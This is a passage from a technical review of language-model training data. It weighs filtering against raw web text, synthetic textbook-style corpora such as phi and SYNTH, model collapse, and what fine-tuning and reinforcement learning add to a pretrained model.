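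The team repeated the comparison between the raw pool and the RefinedWeb rules on larger samples, up to 10 billion tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on the raw pool beat the best RefinedWeb result after about one epoch when the pool held 670 million tokens, three epochs at 2 billion and ten epochs at 10 billion. The largest of these pools was 15 times the size of the smallest but required about 150 times as many training tokens. A model with 80 million parameters never beat the RefinedWeb result on the largest pool, while models with more than 1 billion parameters needed fewer epochs. A larger pool therefore requires a larger model and longer training before filtering stops helping.

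Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to the full pool of 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four epochs. Both times, they estimated that unfiltered text would begin to beat text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules at about 10³⁰ FLOP. They put the largest training runs so far at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast that runs will reach 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

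The two projections agree on compute but describe very different training runs. By the usual compute formula, 10³⁰ FLOP at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model of about 17 trillion parameters on the pool about 42 times over. At four epochs, the same compute would train a model of about 170 trillion parameters. Both runs are far outside current practice, so for now the result indicates the direction in which filtering should change but doesn't justify training on raw Common Crawl.

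The result may partly reflect the small size of the most strictly filtered set, which had only 14 million tokens, few enough for a model to memorise quickly. To check this, the team tested DCLM-Baseline with 100 million tokens, more than the RefinedWeb set had. The pool and the looser filters still did better with enough model size and training. But the 670-million-token pool provides less than one token per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters, while the Chinchilla rule recommends 20. The experiments therefore describe models that are very large for their data, a situation developers reach only when they run out of text.

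Mohri and colleagues relied mainly on loss, measured on cleaned web pages, educational pages and synthetic text. These resemble the text that filters select, so the choice of test should have favoured the filters and is less of a problem than it looks. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisy but agreed with the loss results.

Other gaps are harder to dismiss. The team did no post-training, so nobody knows whether the advantage would remain after it. They used only dense models, which apply all their parameters to every token, unlike Beam and many other large models. Their web text dates from before 2023 and contains little AI writing. Small random samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full crawl, so the full pool has less new text than its size implies. The projection extends results from at most 10 billion tokens to a pool 24,000 times larger, and some of the crossing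 points it relies on are also extrapolations.

The comparison also leaves out the common practice of training on some documents more often than others. It tested only an unfiltered pool, with every document weighted equally, and filtered pools, with the rejected documents removed entirely. Keeping most of the pool and repeating the best documents more often might work better than either.

### Why larger models can tolerate junk

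Random noise seems to waste training more than it corrupts the model. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, trained small models for one epoch on up to 10 billion tokens of web text. They damaged up to half of the documents by swapping half of the tokens in each for random ones. They then fitted the formula

loss = A / N^α + B / (D^β × Q^γ) + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, Q the share of undamaged documents and E the loss that no amount of training can remove. The other letters are constants that the experiments determine. For ordinary language modelling, β and γ both came out at about 0.4, which means that only the product of D and Q matters. Ten billion tokens with half the documents damaged were worth about as much as 5 billion clean ones. The damaged documents taught the model almost nothing, but cost it little beyond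 the compute spent on them.

Junk does more damage when it competes with useful text for room in the model. Mohri and colleagues illustrate this with a very simple network, a single matrix. They suppose that the training examples come from *k* tasks whose inputs never overlap, so the input always reveals which task it belongs to. Each task has one pattern to learn, and a matrix of rank *r* can hold at most *r* independent patterns. With the patterns sorted from strongest to weakest, they prove that the lowest possible error is

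noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²ₖ,

where σ² measures a pattern's strength. The matrix learns the strongest *r* patterns and misses the rest.

A pattern's strength depends partly on how common its task is. Suppose spam makes up 80% of the examples and two useful tasks make up 15% and 5%. If their patterns are unrelated and otherwise equally strong, the values of σ² are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. A matrix of rank 1 learns only the spam. A matrix of rank 2 learns the spam and the more common useful task, and its error is 0.05 above the minimum. Removing the spam would let it learn both useful tasks. A matrix of rank 3 learns all three patterns even with the spam present, so removing the spam doesn't help.

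A language model is far more complicated than one matrix, and the assumption that inputs never overlap is strong. It suits random strings, which look nothing like English, but is less suited to shuffled pages, which use the same words as real pages. As this would suggest, small models had more trouble with shuffled pages than with random strings.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) studied junk that looks exactly like useful text. They invented people with random birth dates, universities and employers, trained models on their biographies and calculated how many bits of these facts each model had stored. Without junk, models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

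They then filled seven-eighths of the training text with junk biographies of another 100 million invented people, so many that the same one rarely appeared twice. Each useful fact still appeared 100 times, which made training eight times longer, but the models stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than with 100 appearances and no junk. Training for longer recovered most of the loss. Compared with the same junk-free run, the shortfall was threefold when each fact appeared 300 times and 1.3-fold when it appeared 1,000 times, which took 80 times as much training as the junk-free run.

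The harm came from the variety of the junk rather than its amount. When the extra biographies repeatedly described the same 1,000 people, the models stored as much useful knowledge as they had without junk. A model soon learns a small set of facts, and the rest of its training can go toward other things. The web has plenty of both repetitive junk, such as boilerplate that appears on millions of pages, and varied junk, such as product serial numbers.

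Allen-Zhu and Li also reduced the shortfall without removing any text. They put a special token in front of every useful biography, and nothing in the training data explained what it meant. When each fact appeared 100 times in training, the token cut the shortfall from 20-fold to twofold, and at 300 times the shortfall disappeared. The token let the model tell from the input which kind of text it was processing, as the matrix example assumes it can. On the web, a developer could do the same by starting each page with its domain name, such as wikipedia.org. The model could then learn which sites have useful text. The experiment used very uniform text, so the benefit on real pages may be smaller.

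### False pages are a different kind of bad text

A large model can ignore junk text if it can recognise it, but nothing marks a false statement on an otherwise normal page as junk. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model whose training data often includes the claim that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn that claim.

They work out when a filter would help. In their simplified account, a model answers a question by a vote among similar training examples. Let *p* be the share of those votes for the right answer, *c* the share of correct examples that the filter keeps and *w* the share of wrong examples that it keeps. Filtering lowers the loss on the question by

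−ln( *p* + (1 − *p*) × *w* / *c* ).

This is positive only when *w* is smaller than *c*, meaning that the filter removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the correct ones. A filter that selects for style may not do that.

To estimate how common false statements are, the team searched Common Crawl for pages with keywords matching questions from four subjects in the MMLU exam. GPT-5 mini then judged whether each page supported the right answer, refuted it or did neither.

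| Exam subject | Pages that support the answer (average) | Pages that refute it (average) |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Most of the matching pages supported neither the correct claim nor the false one. Among the rest, correct pages outnumbered false ones by at least 12 to 1. For astronomy, *p* is about 0.94 if each page counts equally. A perfect filter would lower the loss by only 0.07, and a filter that kept false pages at twice the rate of correct ones would raise it by 0.06. If correct and false pages were equally common, a perfect filter would lower the loss by 0.69.

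These counts support light filtering for textbook facts, but not much beyond them. The team chose subjects with rare keywords, which made the search easier, and few people have a reason to publish falsehoods about the genetics covered in exams. The counts could be quite different for popular myths, health advice and politics.

### Where to set the cut-off today

For the computing budgets that developers have now, the most direct evidence comes from an Apple study, *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025). Its method, BETR, ranks web pages by how closely they resemble the practice questions of standard benchmarks. The researchers trained over 500 models, most of them with 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOP, and always had enough text to avoid repeating any. Models trained on the top 10% of pages matched the benchmark results of models trained on unfiltered pages, using 4.7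 times less compute.

They also compared four cut-offs on Nemotron-CC, a web collection that had already been through light filtering. Keeping the top 3% worked best at 10²⁰ FLOP, the top 10% at around 10²² and the top 30% at 10²³. They fitted the rule

best percentage to keep = 0.00004 × compute^0.25,

so the share grows about 1.8 times for every tenfold increase in compute. Because no text repeated in these runs, a shortage of good text can't explain the trend. Model size probably matters most: when the researchers kept a model's size fixed and only trained it for longer, the best cut-off loosened much more slowly. That fits the finding of Mohri and colleagues that small models never benefit from the unfiltered pool.

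At Beam's pre-training compute of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the rule would keep 54% of the text. Reflection's quality classifiers kept about half of the English text that had passed its simpler rules. The match may be partly luck, since the two teams used different text and different classifiers, and the rule comes from much smaller runs. Still, two independent methods led to keeping far more text than the 10% that worked best for Li and colleagues.

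When text does repeat, the choice is no longer only what to keep but also how often to use it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, a study from ByteDance, treat training as the gathering of information. They sorted web text into tiers by quality and estimated how much a model gains from each tier:

information = density × unique tokens × log K × (1 − e^(−λR / log K)).

Here K is the total number of training tokens, R is the number of times the model goes through the tier, and λ is a rate of learning that rises with model size. The density falls as quality falls, so a fresh token carries about 40% as much information as one from the tier above. The term in the last brackets represents the falling value of repetition, rising quickly at first and then levelling off. Larger models learn more from each pass, so the term levels off sooner for them and there is more reason to move them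 on to other text.

The team fitted the formula on models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. The formula then predicted, with an average error of 0.15%, the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion training tokens. The team also used it to search for the best mix from a source of 500 billion tokens. Their results give the following numbers of epochs for each tier.

| Model and training length | Best 5% of the text | Next 15% | Next 20% | Remaining 60% |
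|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 9.1 | 0.9 | under 0.1 | almost none |
| 1.2 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 19.8 | 6.6 | under 0.1 | almost none |
| 7 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 6.6 | 1.8 | under 0.1 | almost none |
| 7 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 15.8 | 5.2 | 2.1 | almost none |

The larger model with the longer training run uses a substantial amount of third-tier text, while the smaller one uses very little. All four mixes use the best text far more than four times. The four-epoch limit applies to repeating a whole dataset instead of adding fresh text of equal quality, whereas here the alternative to repetition is worse text. These mixes are predictions, but a mix the team found the same way for a 2.5-billion-parameter model did beat the others they trained.

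*How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* gives more evidence that small experiments can favour the wrong filter. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained over 2,000 models of up to 8 billion parameters on 23 versions of Common Crawl and fitted a separate scaling curve to each version. The curves often crossed. A filter could lower the loss in small runs but also make it fall more slowly as the runs grew. The ranking of the filters also changed depending on whether compute, model size or text was in short supply. The researchers recommend comparing whole curves over several sizes, though their own curves extend far beyond the runs they trained.

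Nearly all of these studies find that more compute, and especially a larger model, makes it worthwhile to keep more text. But the experiments from Apple and Oxford, with models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, showed no clear trend with compute. Estimates differ on how much compute it takes before filtering stops helping. Taken literally, the BETR rule reaches that point, where 100% of the text is kept, at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, within the range of today's largest runs. Mohri and colleagues put it at 10³⁰ FLOP.

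The BETR rule applies to ranking pages that have already passed basic checks, while the higher figure applies to dropping those checks as well. Removing broken, repetitive and foreign-language pages from an English model's training text should therefore keep helping at computing budgets well above today's. Discarding nine-tenths of the remaining readable pages suits small models and short training runs, but is probably already too strict for the largest models.

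## Training only on textbook-style and synthetic text

A developer who runs short of good web pages can have a language model write more text. In *Phi-4 Technical Report*, Abdin, Eldan and colleagues (2024) suggest two reasons why a model may learn more from such text. A person writing up a mathematics problem may put the answer before the steps that lead to it, which makes the answer hard to predict. A language model produces each token from the ones before it, so another model can learn to follow the same steps. Synthetic text can also be written in the form of the answers users will want. If a fact appears only in forum posts, a model will give it a low probability in a conversation with a user.

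### How developers make a curated corpus

The developer first chooses seeds, the topics or passages that the new text will be about. SYNTH, the corpus behind *It's All Training*, starts from about 50,000 articles that Wikipedia's editors list as vital, plus 8,698 specialised articles on law, medicine and chemistry. Abdin and colleagues used passages from web pages, books and code, along with questions from forums. They had a model answer each question several times, then discarded questions as too easy if all the answers agreed, or as too hard or unclear if the answers were entirely inconsistent.

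A prompt then turns each seed into a lesson. *Intellecta Cognitiva* (2024), which describes a dataset for teaching academic subjects and reasoning, includes a typical prompt. The model receives a question with its answer and identifies the concepts needed to solve it. Then it writes a textbook with a chapter on each concept, from simplest to most complex, with examples and exercises.

Reusing one prompt produces nearly the same lesson each time. Gunasekar and colleagues warn that this happens even when the instructions vary somewhat, because language models tend to produce the most common phrasings. To vary phi-1's training data, they specified a topic and an audience for each textbook passage and a function name for each exercise. The SYNTH team used every seed passage 100 times and randomly varied six features of the questions, including difficulty, language and the asker's expertise.

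How developers check the results depends on the subject. They can run generated code against tests. For arithmetic, the SYNTH team changed the numbers in about 3,000 problem templates and recomputed the solutions. For facts, the generating model is given the source passage. Langlais (2025) explains in *SYNTH*, the post that announced the corpus, that the model writes out its reasoning as if the answer had not been provided, so that the student model learns to work toward answers. The source texts used as seeds also need checking, because Abdin and colleagues found that minor errors in them could severely damage the generated text.

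Finally, developers remove training text that overlaps with test questions. This can miss reworded questions, so Abdin and colleagues also tested phi-4 on American mathematics competitions held after they had collected their data. Phi-4 scored higher than much larger models, and the questions could not have been in its training data.

### The phi models and the return of web text

Microsoft's phi models are the best-known attempt to train on this kind of text. The first, phi-1, had 1.3 billion parameters and wrote short Python functions. Gunasekar and colleagues had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code files for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings and used it to reduce 35 billion tokens of code to about 6 billion. They added just under 1 billion tokens of textbooks written by GPT-3.5. After about eight passes over this data, the model solved 29% of the problems in HumanEval, a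 test of writing functions to match a description. Fine-tuning on 180 million tokens of synthetic exercises raised its score to 50.6%. StarCoder, which had 15.5 billion parameters and was trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 33.6%.

A version with 350 million parameters scored 12.2% on HumanEval when trained on unfiltered code, 17.7% on filtered code and 20.1% with the textbooks added. The largest gain came from fine-tuning on the exercises, which raised the score to 45%. The exercises had the same form as the test, although the team had checked them for problems similar to HumanEval's.

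Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) extended the method to general knowledge and everyday reasoning with phi-1.5, described in *Textbooks Are All You Need II*. They kept phi-1's training data and added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic text on 20,000 topics. Only the filtered code in phi-1's data, about 6 billion tokens, was written by people. For comparison, they trained two more 1.3-billion-parameter models, one on filtered web text and code, and one on a mix of web and synthetic text. The table gives the scores in percent.

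| Test | Filtered web text | phi-1.5 (nearly all synthetic) | Mix of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 60.4 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| HellaSwag (plausible next sentence) | 47.8 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| MMLU | 30.9 | 37.6 | 37.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics, solved by writing code) | under 3 | 40.2 | 44.6 |
| HumanEval | 17.2 | 34.1 | 41.4 |

Synthetic text gave much better results than web text in mathematics and programming but made no difference on HellaSwag. A mix of the two did slightly better still, perhaps partly because the model that used it was trained on 300 billion tokens and phi-1.5 on only 150 billion. Synthetic text's main weakness later turned out to be its poor coverage of obscure facts, which did not show up in these scores because few of the test questions depend on such facts.

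The phi-3 models were trained first mostly on filtered web text and then mostly on synthetic text. While preparing phi-4, Abdin and colleagues again tried leaving out web text, training a 13-billion-parameter model on synthetic text alone, with more than 20 passes over each source. Compared with phi-3-medium, which has 14 billion parameters, the synthetic-only model scored 12.1 points higher on HumanEval and 4.9 higher on MATH, a set of competition problems. But it scored 14.8 points lower on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge. When rewritten web pages made up half of the training text, the gap on TriviaQA fell to 7.7 points.

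A likely reason is that textbooks repeat the central facts of a subject, while the web also mentions huge numbers of minor people, places and events. Rewritten web pages keep some of those details. The team also found that models trained only on synthetic text made up more facts. Fresh web text added little to reasoning, though. In runs of equal length, models trained on 12 passes through the synthetic text scored higher on MMLU than models trained on 4 passes, with new web pages making up the rest.

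Web text therefore returned mainly to supply knowledge. The finished phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and trained on about 10 trillion tokens.

| Source | Share of training | Unique tokens | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered web pages | 15% | 1.3 trillion | 1.2 |
| Rewritten web pages | 15% | 290 billion | 5.2 |
| Other synthetic text | 40% | 290 billion | 13.8 |
| Code, partly synthetic | 20% | 820 billion | 2.4 |
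| Academic papers, books and similar sources | 10% | 580 billion | 1.7 |

With this mix, the base model scored 0.7 points below phi-3-medium on TriviaQA and 8.9 points above it on MATH. In shorter test runs, mixes with more synthetic text had slightly higher average scores, but the team chose this one because it did better on knowledge.

Phi-4's factual recall remained weak. It scored 3.0 on SimpleQA, a set of short questions about obscure facts, compared with 7.6 for phi-3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o. Part of the drop from phi-3 is deliberate, because post-training taught phi-4 to decline questions it could not answer, which lowers its score. The base model scored higher but also rarely answered correctly. Size also matters, since Qwen 2.5, with the same number of parameters as phi-4, scored 5.4, while Llama 3.3, with five times as many, scored 20.9. Even after post-training, phi-4 sometimes makes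 up a biography when asked about a person with a plausible name.

### SYNTH and the web baselines

*It's All Training* returns to fully synthetic training and attributes earlier problems partly to using only the textbook format. Its dataset, SYNTH, also contains arithmetic, creative writing, editing tasks, multiple-choice questions and questions to answer from supplied documents, but no code. The team used SYNTH to train Monad, which has 56 million parameters, and three Baguettotron models with 321 million, 594 million and 13.2 billion. The largest uses only 1.05 billion parameters for each token.

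The comparison of 600-million-parameter models also covered open questions. Only the two web baselines in it were fine-tuned. A further run left out SYNTH's reasoning traces, the worked steps before each answer.

| Pre-training text | Average of 22 multiple-choice tests | Average of 8 open-question tests |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | 26.1% | 10.2% |
| Educational PDF documents | 25.1% | 13.5% |
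| SYNTH | 42.2% | 24.3% |
| SYNTH without reasoning traces | 41.8% | 22.0% |

The SYNTH model led by 11 to 14 points on open questions and by 16 to 17 on multiple-choice tests. Removing the reasoning traces made little difference to the averages, so the traces do not explain most of SYNTH's lead. However, removing them lowered the score on one test of truthfulness by 9.1 points and on one test of nuclear engineering by 10. Each version had only one training run, so chance may account for part of these differences.

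The baselines were at a disadvantage, partly because they had seen far fewer questions and answers. They may also have been able to produce correct answers but not match them to the right letter on the multiple-choice tests, where both scored close to chance even after fine-tuning on nearly 40,000 exam questions. The open questions are fairer because they require no letters, and on them the lead over the baselines was smaller in points but still large.

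The two baselines are also poor examples of the broad recipe because neither trained on a broad mix of text. The experiment mainly compares curated synthetic text with curated text written by people. The SYNTH model's training data came from about 80 million tokens of seed text, compared with 9 billion tokens of source text for the Wikipedia model. Over roughly two epochs of SYNTH, the model trained on material from each seed passage about 200 times in different wordings, while the Wikipedia model trained on each article 17 times in the same wording.

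Comparisons with other companies' small models are a closer test of broad pre-training. Qwen3-0.6B, which was trained on about 36 trillion tokens, scored 4.7 points higher than the SYNTH models on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points higher on open questions. The 600-million-parameter Baguettotron came within those margins after training on 158 billion tokens, less than a two-hundredth as many. At this size, training only on curated data appears to be much more efficient but not to produce a better model.

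A different test reversed the ranking of SYNTH and web text. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens of several datasets. SYNTH averaged 10.0 on their 12 benchmarks, compared with 13.8 for DCLM-Baseline, the strictly filtered web set, and trailed it on every one. They posed each question as text to complete, after three examples, while *It's All Training* used a chat format and let the SYNTH models reason first, as in their training. Also, 21 billion tokens is only about a quarter of SYNTH, and a fifth of SYNTH is not in English. Each setup probably favoured one side, so the size of SYNTH's lead in *It's All Training* reflects the form of the test as much as the quality of the text.

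A SYNTH model's knowledge depends heavily on its seeds. *It's All Training* tested the largest Baguettotron on 500 subjects from the seed articles. The model declined to answer for 20% of them, and 82% of its checkable claims about the rest were right. On 600 subjects outside the seeds, it declined 67%, and its accuracy on the rest fell to 62%. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token, declined only 7% of the outside subjects, and 81% of its checkable claims were right. The SYNTH model often declined when it lacked the relevant facts, but its knowledge was much narrower than OLMoE's.

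For this reason, the result is unlikely to carry over to large models. At the highest rate that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, about 2 bits per parameter, a model with 600 million parameters can store about 1.2 billion bits. The vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, so each seed token takes at most 16 bits, and all 80 million take at most about 1.3 billion. The model therefore has room for nearly all of its seed tokens. A model with 60 billion parameters would have room for nearly a hundred times as many.

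More seeds would raise that limit, but a corpus that covered as much as the web would essentially be a rewrite of the web. Langlais also doubts that fully synthetic training can yet produce a model like GPT-5.

### Mixing synthetic text with web text

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of synthetic text across more than 1,000 training runs. For the first kind, a model with 7 billion parameters rewrote web pages as encyclopedia-style prose or as questions and answers. For the second, it wrote new textbook chapters from keywords. The researchers trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on these texts, unfiltered web text or mixtures, then measured their loss on varied text written by people.

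Rephrased pages alone were no better than web text, and textbooks alone were clearly worse. In the longer runs, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. For a model with 1 billion parameters, adding one-third textbooks began to help after about 20 billion tokens, but two-thirds textbooks gave worse results than web text alone.

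Larger models seemed to benefit less from synthetic text. Kang and colleagues extrapolated their curves to model sizes they had not trained, keeping the training data at 50 billion tokens. In these projections, rephrased text alone did worse than web text, and the benefit of making textbooks one-third of the data shrank. They estimated that the best share of rephrased text was about 30%. Their web text was unfiltered, so synthetic text might be less useful compared with well-filtered pages.

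Niklaus and colleagues compared training on rewritten pages with training on filtered ones. Usually, half of the training text in their rewriting experiments was pages that FineWeb-Edu's classifier had scored 4 or 5 for educational value, and the other half was rewritten versions of such pages. Simply rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia gave an average score of 13.1, below DCLM-Baseline's 13.8. Turning them into more structured forms did better.

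| What the model made from each page | Synthetic text only | Half synthetic, half web |
|---|---|---|
| A mathematics problem with a worked solution | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| A table with a question and answer | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| A list of frequently asked questions | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| A tutorial | 12.3 | 14.3 |

Adding web text improved the results for all four kinds of synthetic text, though it made little difference for mathematics problems, which beat DCLM-Baseline even without it. It helped especially with everyday language, where synthetic text was weak. Rewriting also made use of pages that a filter would discard. Training on good pages alone gave a score of 11.8, and replacing half of them with rewritten versions of the lowest-scoring pages raised it to 13.0.

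The best share of synthetic text in this study was 60% to 80%, about twice the figure from Kang and colleagues. Much of the gap is probably because Kang and colleagues measured loss on varied human writing, while this study used benchmarks. To get a low loss, a model must predict text on many subjects and in many styles, whereas benchmarks consist largely of questions, which synthetic text often resembles. Niklaus and colleagues warn that text that matches the benchmark format isn't necessarily better training text in general. A developer who wants a model with wide knowledge should therefore use less synthetic text than benchmark scores alone suggest.

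They used these findings to build FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens in the four formats. Training on its tables mixed with good web pages gave an average score of 17.2, the highest in the study. But their training runs covered only 21 billion tokens, so the runs do not show how well the advantage would hold up over trillions.

### Does the curated recipe depend on the broad one?

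One objection is that training only on curated data just moves the broad training to another model. GPT-3.5, which wrote phi-1's textbooks, had trained on far more than textbooks. The SYNTH team generated its corpus with smaller models, which it built mainly on Google's Gemma 3 and trained using 81,264 responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On this view, a student model that trains on 158 billion tokens seems efficient only because the count leaves out its teacher models' training data.

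Someone building a new model can reply that the teacher already exists, so only the student's text and the added compute matter. That compute can be significant. *It's All Training* reports about 6,100 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) for generating the final corpus and 843 for pre-training the 600-million-parameter model. Counting all the generation hours toward that model brings its total to about seven times that of either web baseline. Dividing them among the four models trained on SYNTH lowers the ratio to about 2.4. These figures leave out the calls to Gemini.

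The teacher does not need to be very capable if it only rewrites existing pages. Niklaus and colleagues found that a teacher with 1 billion parameters worked about as well as ones with 12 or 27 billion, even when the student had 6.2 billion. A teacher with 270 million was clearly worse. For FinePhrase they used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, which wrote the whole dataset in about 14,700 GPU-hours. The source page supplies the facts, so the teacher mainly has to reorganise them. But the pages still come from the web, so these results do not show that developers can do without broad data.

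A student model can also outperform its teacher on tasks where answers are easy to check. GPT-4o was phi-4's teacher, yet Abdin and colleagues report that phi-4 outscored it by 80.4 to 74.6 on MATH and 56.1 to 50.6 on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. They kept answers on which repeated attempts agreed and ran generated code against tests, which made the training text more reliable than GPT-4o's typical output. Phi-4 scored far below GPT-4o on SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts that a model cannot work out by reasoning if it never learned them.

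The reply is convincing for a developer making a small or specialised model. But it doesn't show that the field could abandon broad training, because someone still has to produce the teacher models and most of the source material. A developer who wants a model with wider knowledge than any existing teacher also needs sources other than those teachers.

### Loss of variety

Training each generation of models on the output of the last can also reduce quality and variety, which researchers call model collapse. Rare content is especially at risk. Suppose only one of a million documents mentions some minor fact, and a model trained on them reproduces the frequency of every fact perfectly. If it writes a million new documents, each has a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning the fact, so the chance that none of them does is about 37%. A model trained only on the new documents cannot recover a fact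 they omit. After five such rounds, the fact will have disappeared in about 73% of cases.

In practice, corpus makers usually interrupt this process by returning to human-written sources for seeds or mixing in web text. In a single round of training on model output, Kang and colleagues saw no sign of collapse with rephrased pages, but mixtures containing synthetic textbooks showed patterns that theories of collapse predict. The difference makes sense because a rephrased page keeps much of the original's content, while a chapter written from a keyword depends on what the generator is most likely to write about that keyword.

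Other things matter besides variety of content. Of the training sets compared, unfiltered web text had the widest vocabulary and matched the test text's word frequencies most closely, yet it did not give the lowest loss.

Synthetic text can be repetitive in form even when the facts vary. Niklaus and colleagues prompted two small models to turn web pages into mathematics problems. Qwen 3 wrote a complete problem and solution in all 1,000 sampled outputs, while SmolLM2 gave complete solutions in only 68% of cases. Models trained on SmolLM2's text still performed better. In a larger sample, 7,619 of Qwen 3's 10,000 outputs began with "Problem:", whereas SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings.

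The researchers conclude that variety matters more than following the format exactly, but their evidence is only suggestive. Across their experiments, rigid formatting was only weakly linked to lower scores (a correlation of −0.29), and SmolLM2 had previously trained on rewriting tasks, which may explain some of its advantage.

Random changes to a prompt can vary the wording and style of synthetic text, but they cannot add subjects that the seeds leave out. *It's All Training* acknowledges that its seeds reflect what contributors to the English Wikipedia consider important. SYNTH's questions in Polish or Italian come from the same seeds, so they add little that is specific to Poland or Italy.

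## What fine-tuning on good answers adds to a broadly trained model

A model trained on web text can continue a lecture, a quarrel or an advertisement, but it doesn't learn from pre-training which of these a user wants. Developers who pre-train on broad data use post-training for that. Post-training uses little data compared with pre-training but changes the model's behaviour a great deal, so researchers disagree about how much it teaches the model and how much it only brings out abilities the model already has.

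### What each stage changes

The first stage, fine-tuning on example answers, works much like pre-training. It raises the probability of each next token, but in text that consists of requests followed by good answers. The model learns to follow a question with an answer, and it picks up the length, tone and layout of the examples. It doesn't learn from its own mistakes, because it trains only on answers that someone has judged to be good.

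Preference training starts from the model's own answers. A reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Preference training can therefore discourage bad habits, such as padding, that good examples would only leave out.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks replaces the reward model with a test, such as whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is right. In a common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage":

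advantage = (its score − the group's average score) / standard deviation of the group's scores.

Training raises the probability of attempts with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. If two of eight attempts are right and score 1, while the rest score 0, each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is most likely with the hardest problems, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

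Early fine-tuning used very little data compared with pre-training. To make InstructGPT, OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 example answers. If an example averaged 500 tokens, that stage covered 6.5 million tokens, or one for every 46,000 tokens of pre-training.

### The selection hypothesis

Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model almost certainly knew less, but it did what people asked. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model called LIMA on only 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training" and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style of response to use.

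A toy model shows how so few examples could be enough. Suppose a base model is a mixture of writers, in which a careful expert has 5% of the weight and the others share 95%. The odds that the expert writes the next answer are 1:19. Now fine-tune the model on ten examples, each of which the expert is three times as likely to write as the others are. By Bayes' rule, each example multiplies the odds by three, so ten multiply them by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which brings them to about 3,100:1. The expert has learned nothing new but now writes 99.97% of the answers.

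A rare expert needs only slightly more evidence. If the expert's starting weight is one in a million, 13 such examples would make the expert more likely than all the others together. But if the starting weight is zero, no number of examples can raise it. The other writers also remain in the mixture, so eight examples favoring them would bring the odds down to 9:19, and ten would restore the odds to 1:19.

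In the toy model, pre-training on varied text makes the mixture more likely to include the expert a developer needs, but it also brings in careless and malicious writers. A curated corpus gives those writers little weight from the start, but may leave out some of the experts. Real networks are not mixtures of separate writers, however, and fine-tuning can also add facts, though this can make the model less accurate.

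InstructGPT and LIMA are weak evidence for the strong form of the hypothesis, because they show that a little data makes a base model much more useful in conversation, but not that more data would add nothing. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) provides a more exact test. It defines the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on it. If access to a trained model makes the shortest program much shorter, the model must already contain most of the information the task requires. Such a program might hold a compressed prompt, a few fine-tuning examples or a small set of changes to the model's parameters.

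They tried this with models of 3, 7 and 32 billion parameters on school mathematics, translation and following instructions. Programs as small as 151 kilobytes produced strong performance on some of the tasks. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a 151-kilobyte program is roughly 1/90,000 of its size. No method can guarantee finding the shortest possible program, so the smallest program that works may be even smaller.

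Getting the best performance out of a base model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, programs several orders of magnitude shorter reached the same scores. Vergara-Browne and colleagues also describe critics who found that many tasks keep improving with more fine-tuning and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete. The measurements can fit both views, because the base model holds most of the information but post-training makes it much easier to use.

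Post-training can also make information harder to use. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested the hypothesis by intervening on models' internal states before and after post-training. The results supported the hypothesis for how the models represented the text they had read. But in some models, including Gemma 3 and OLMo 3 Think, less of that information was available at the point where the model gives its answer.

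### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The selection hypothesis is about learning to talk to users. Reinforcement learning has since produced much larger gains in mathematics and programming, and it is less obvious that models already had those abilities before that training. Researchers usually test this by giving a model many attempts at each problem and counting it as solved if any attempt succeeds.

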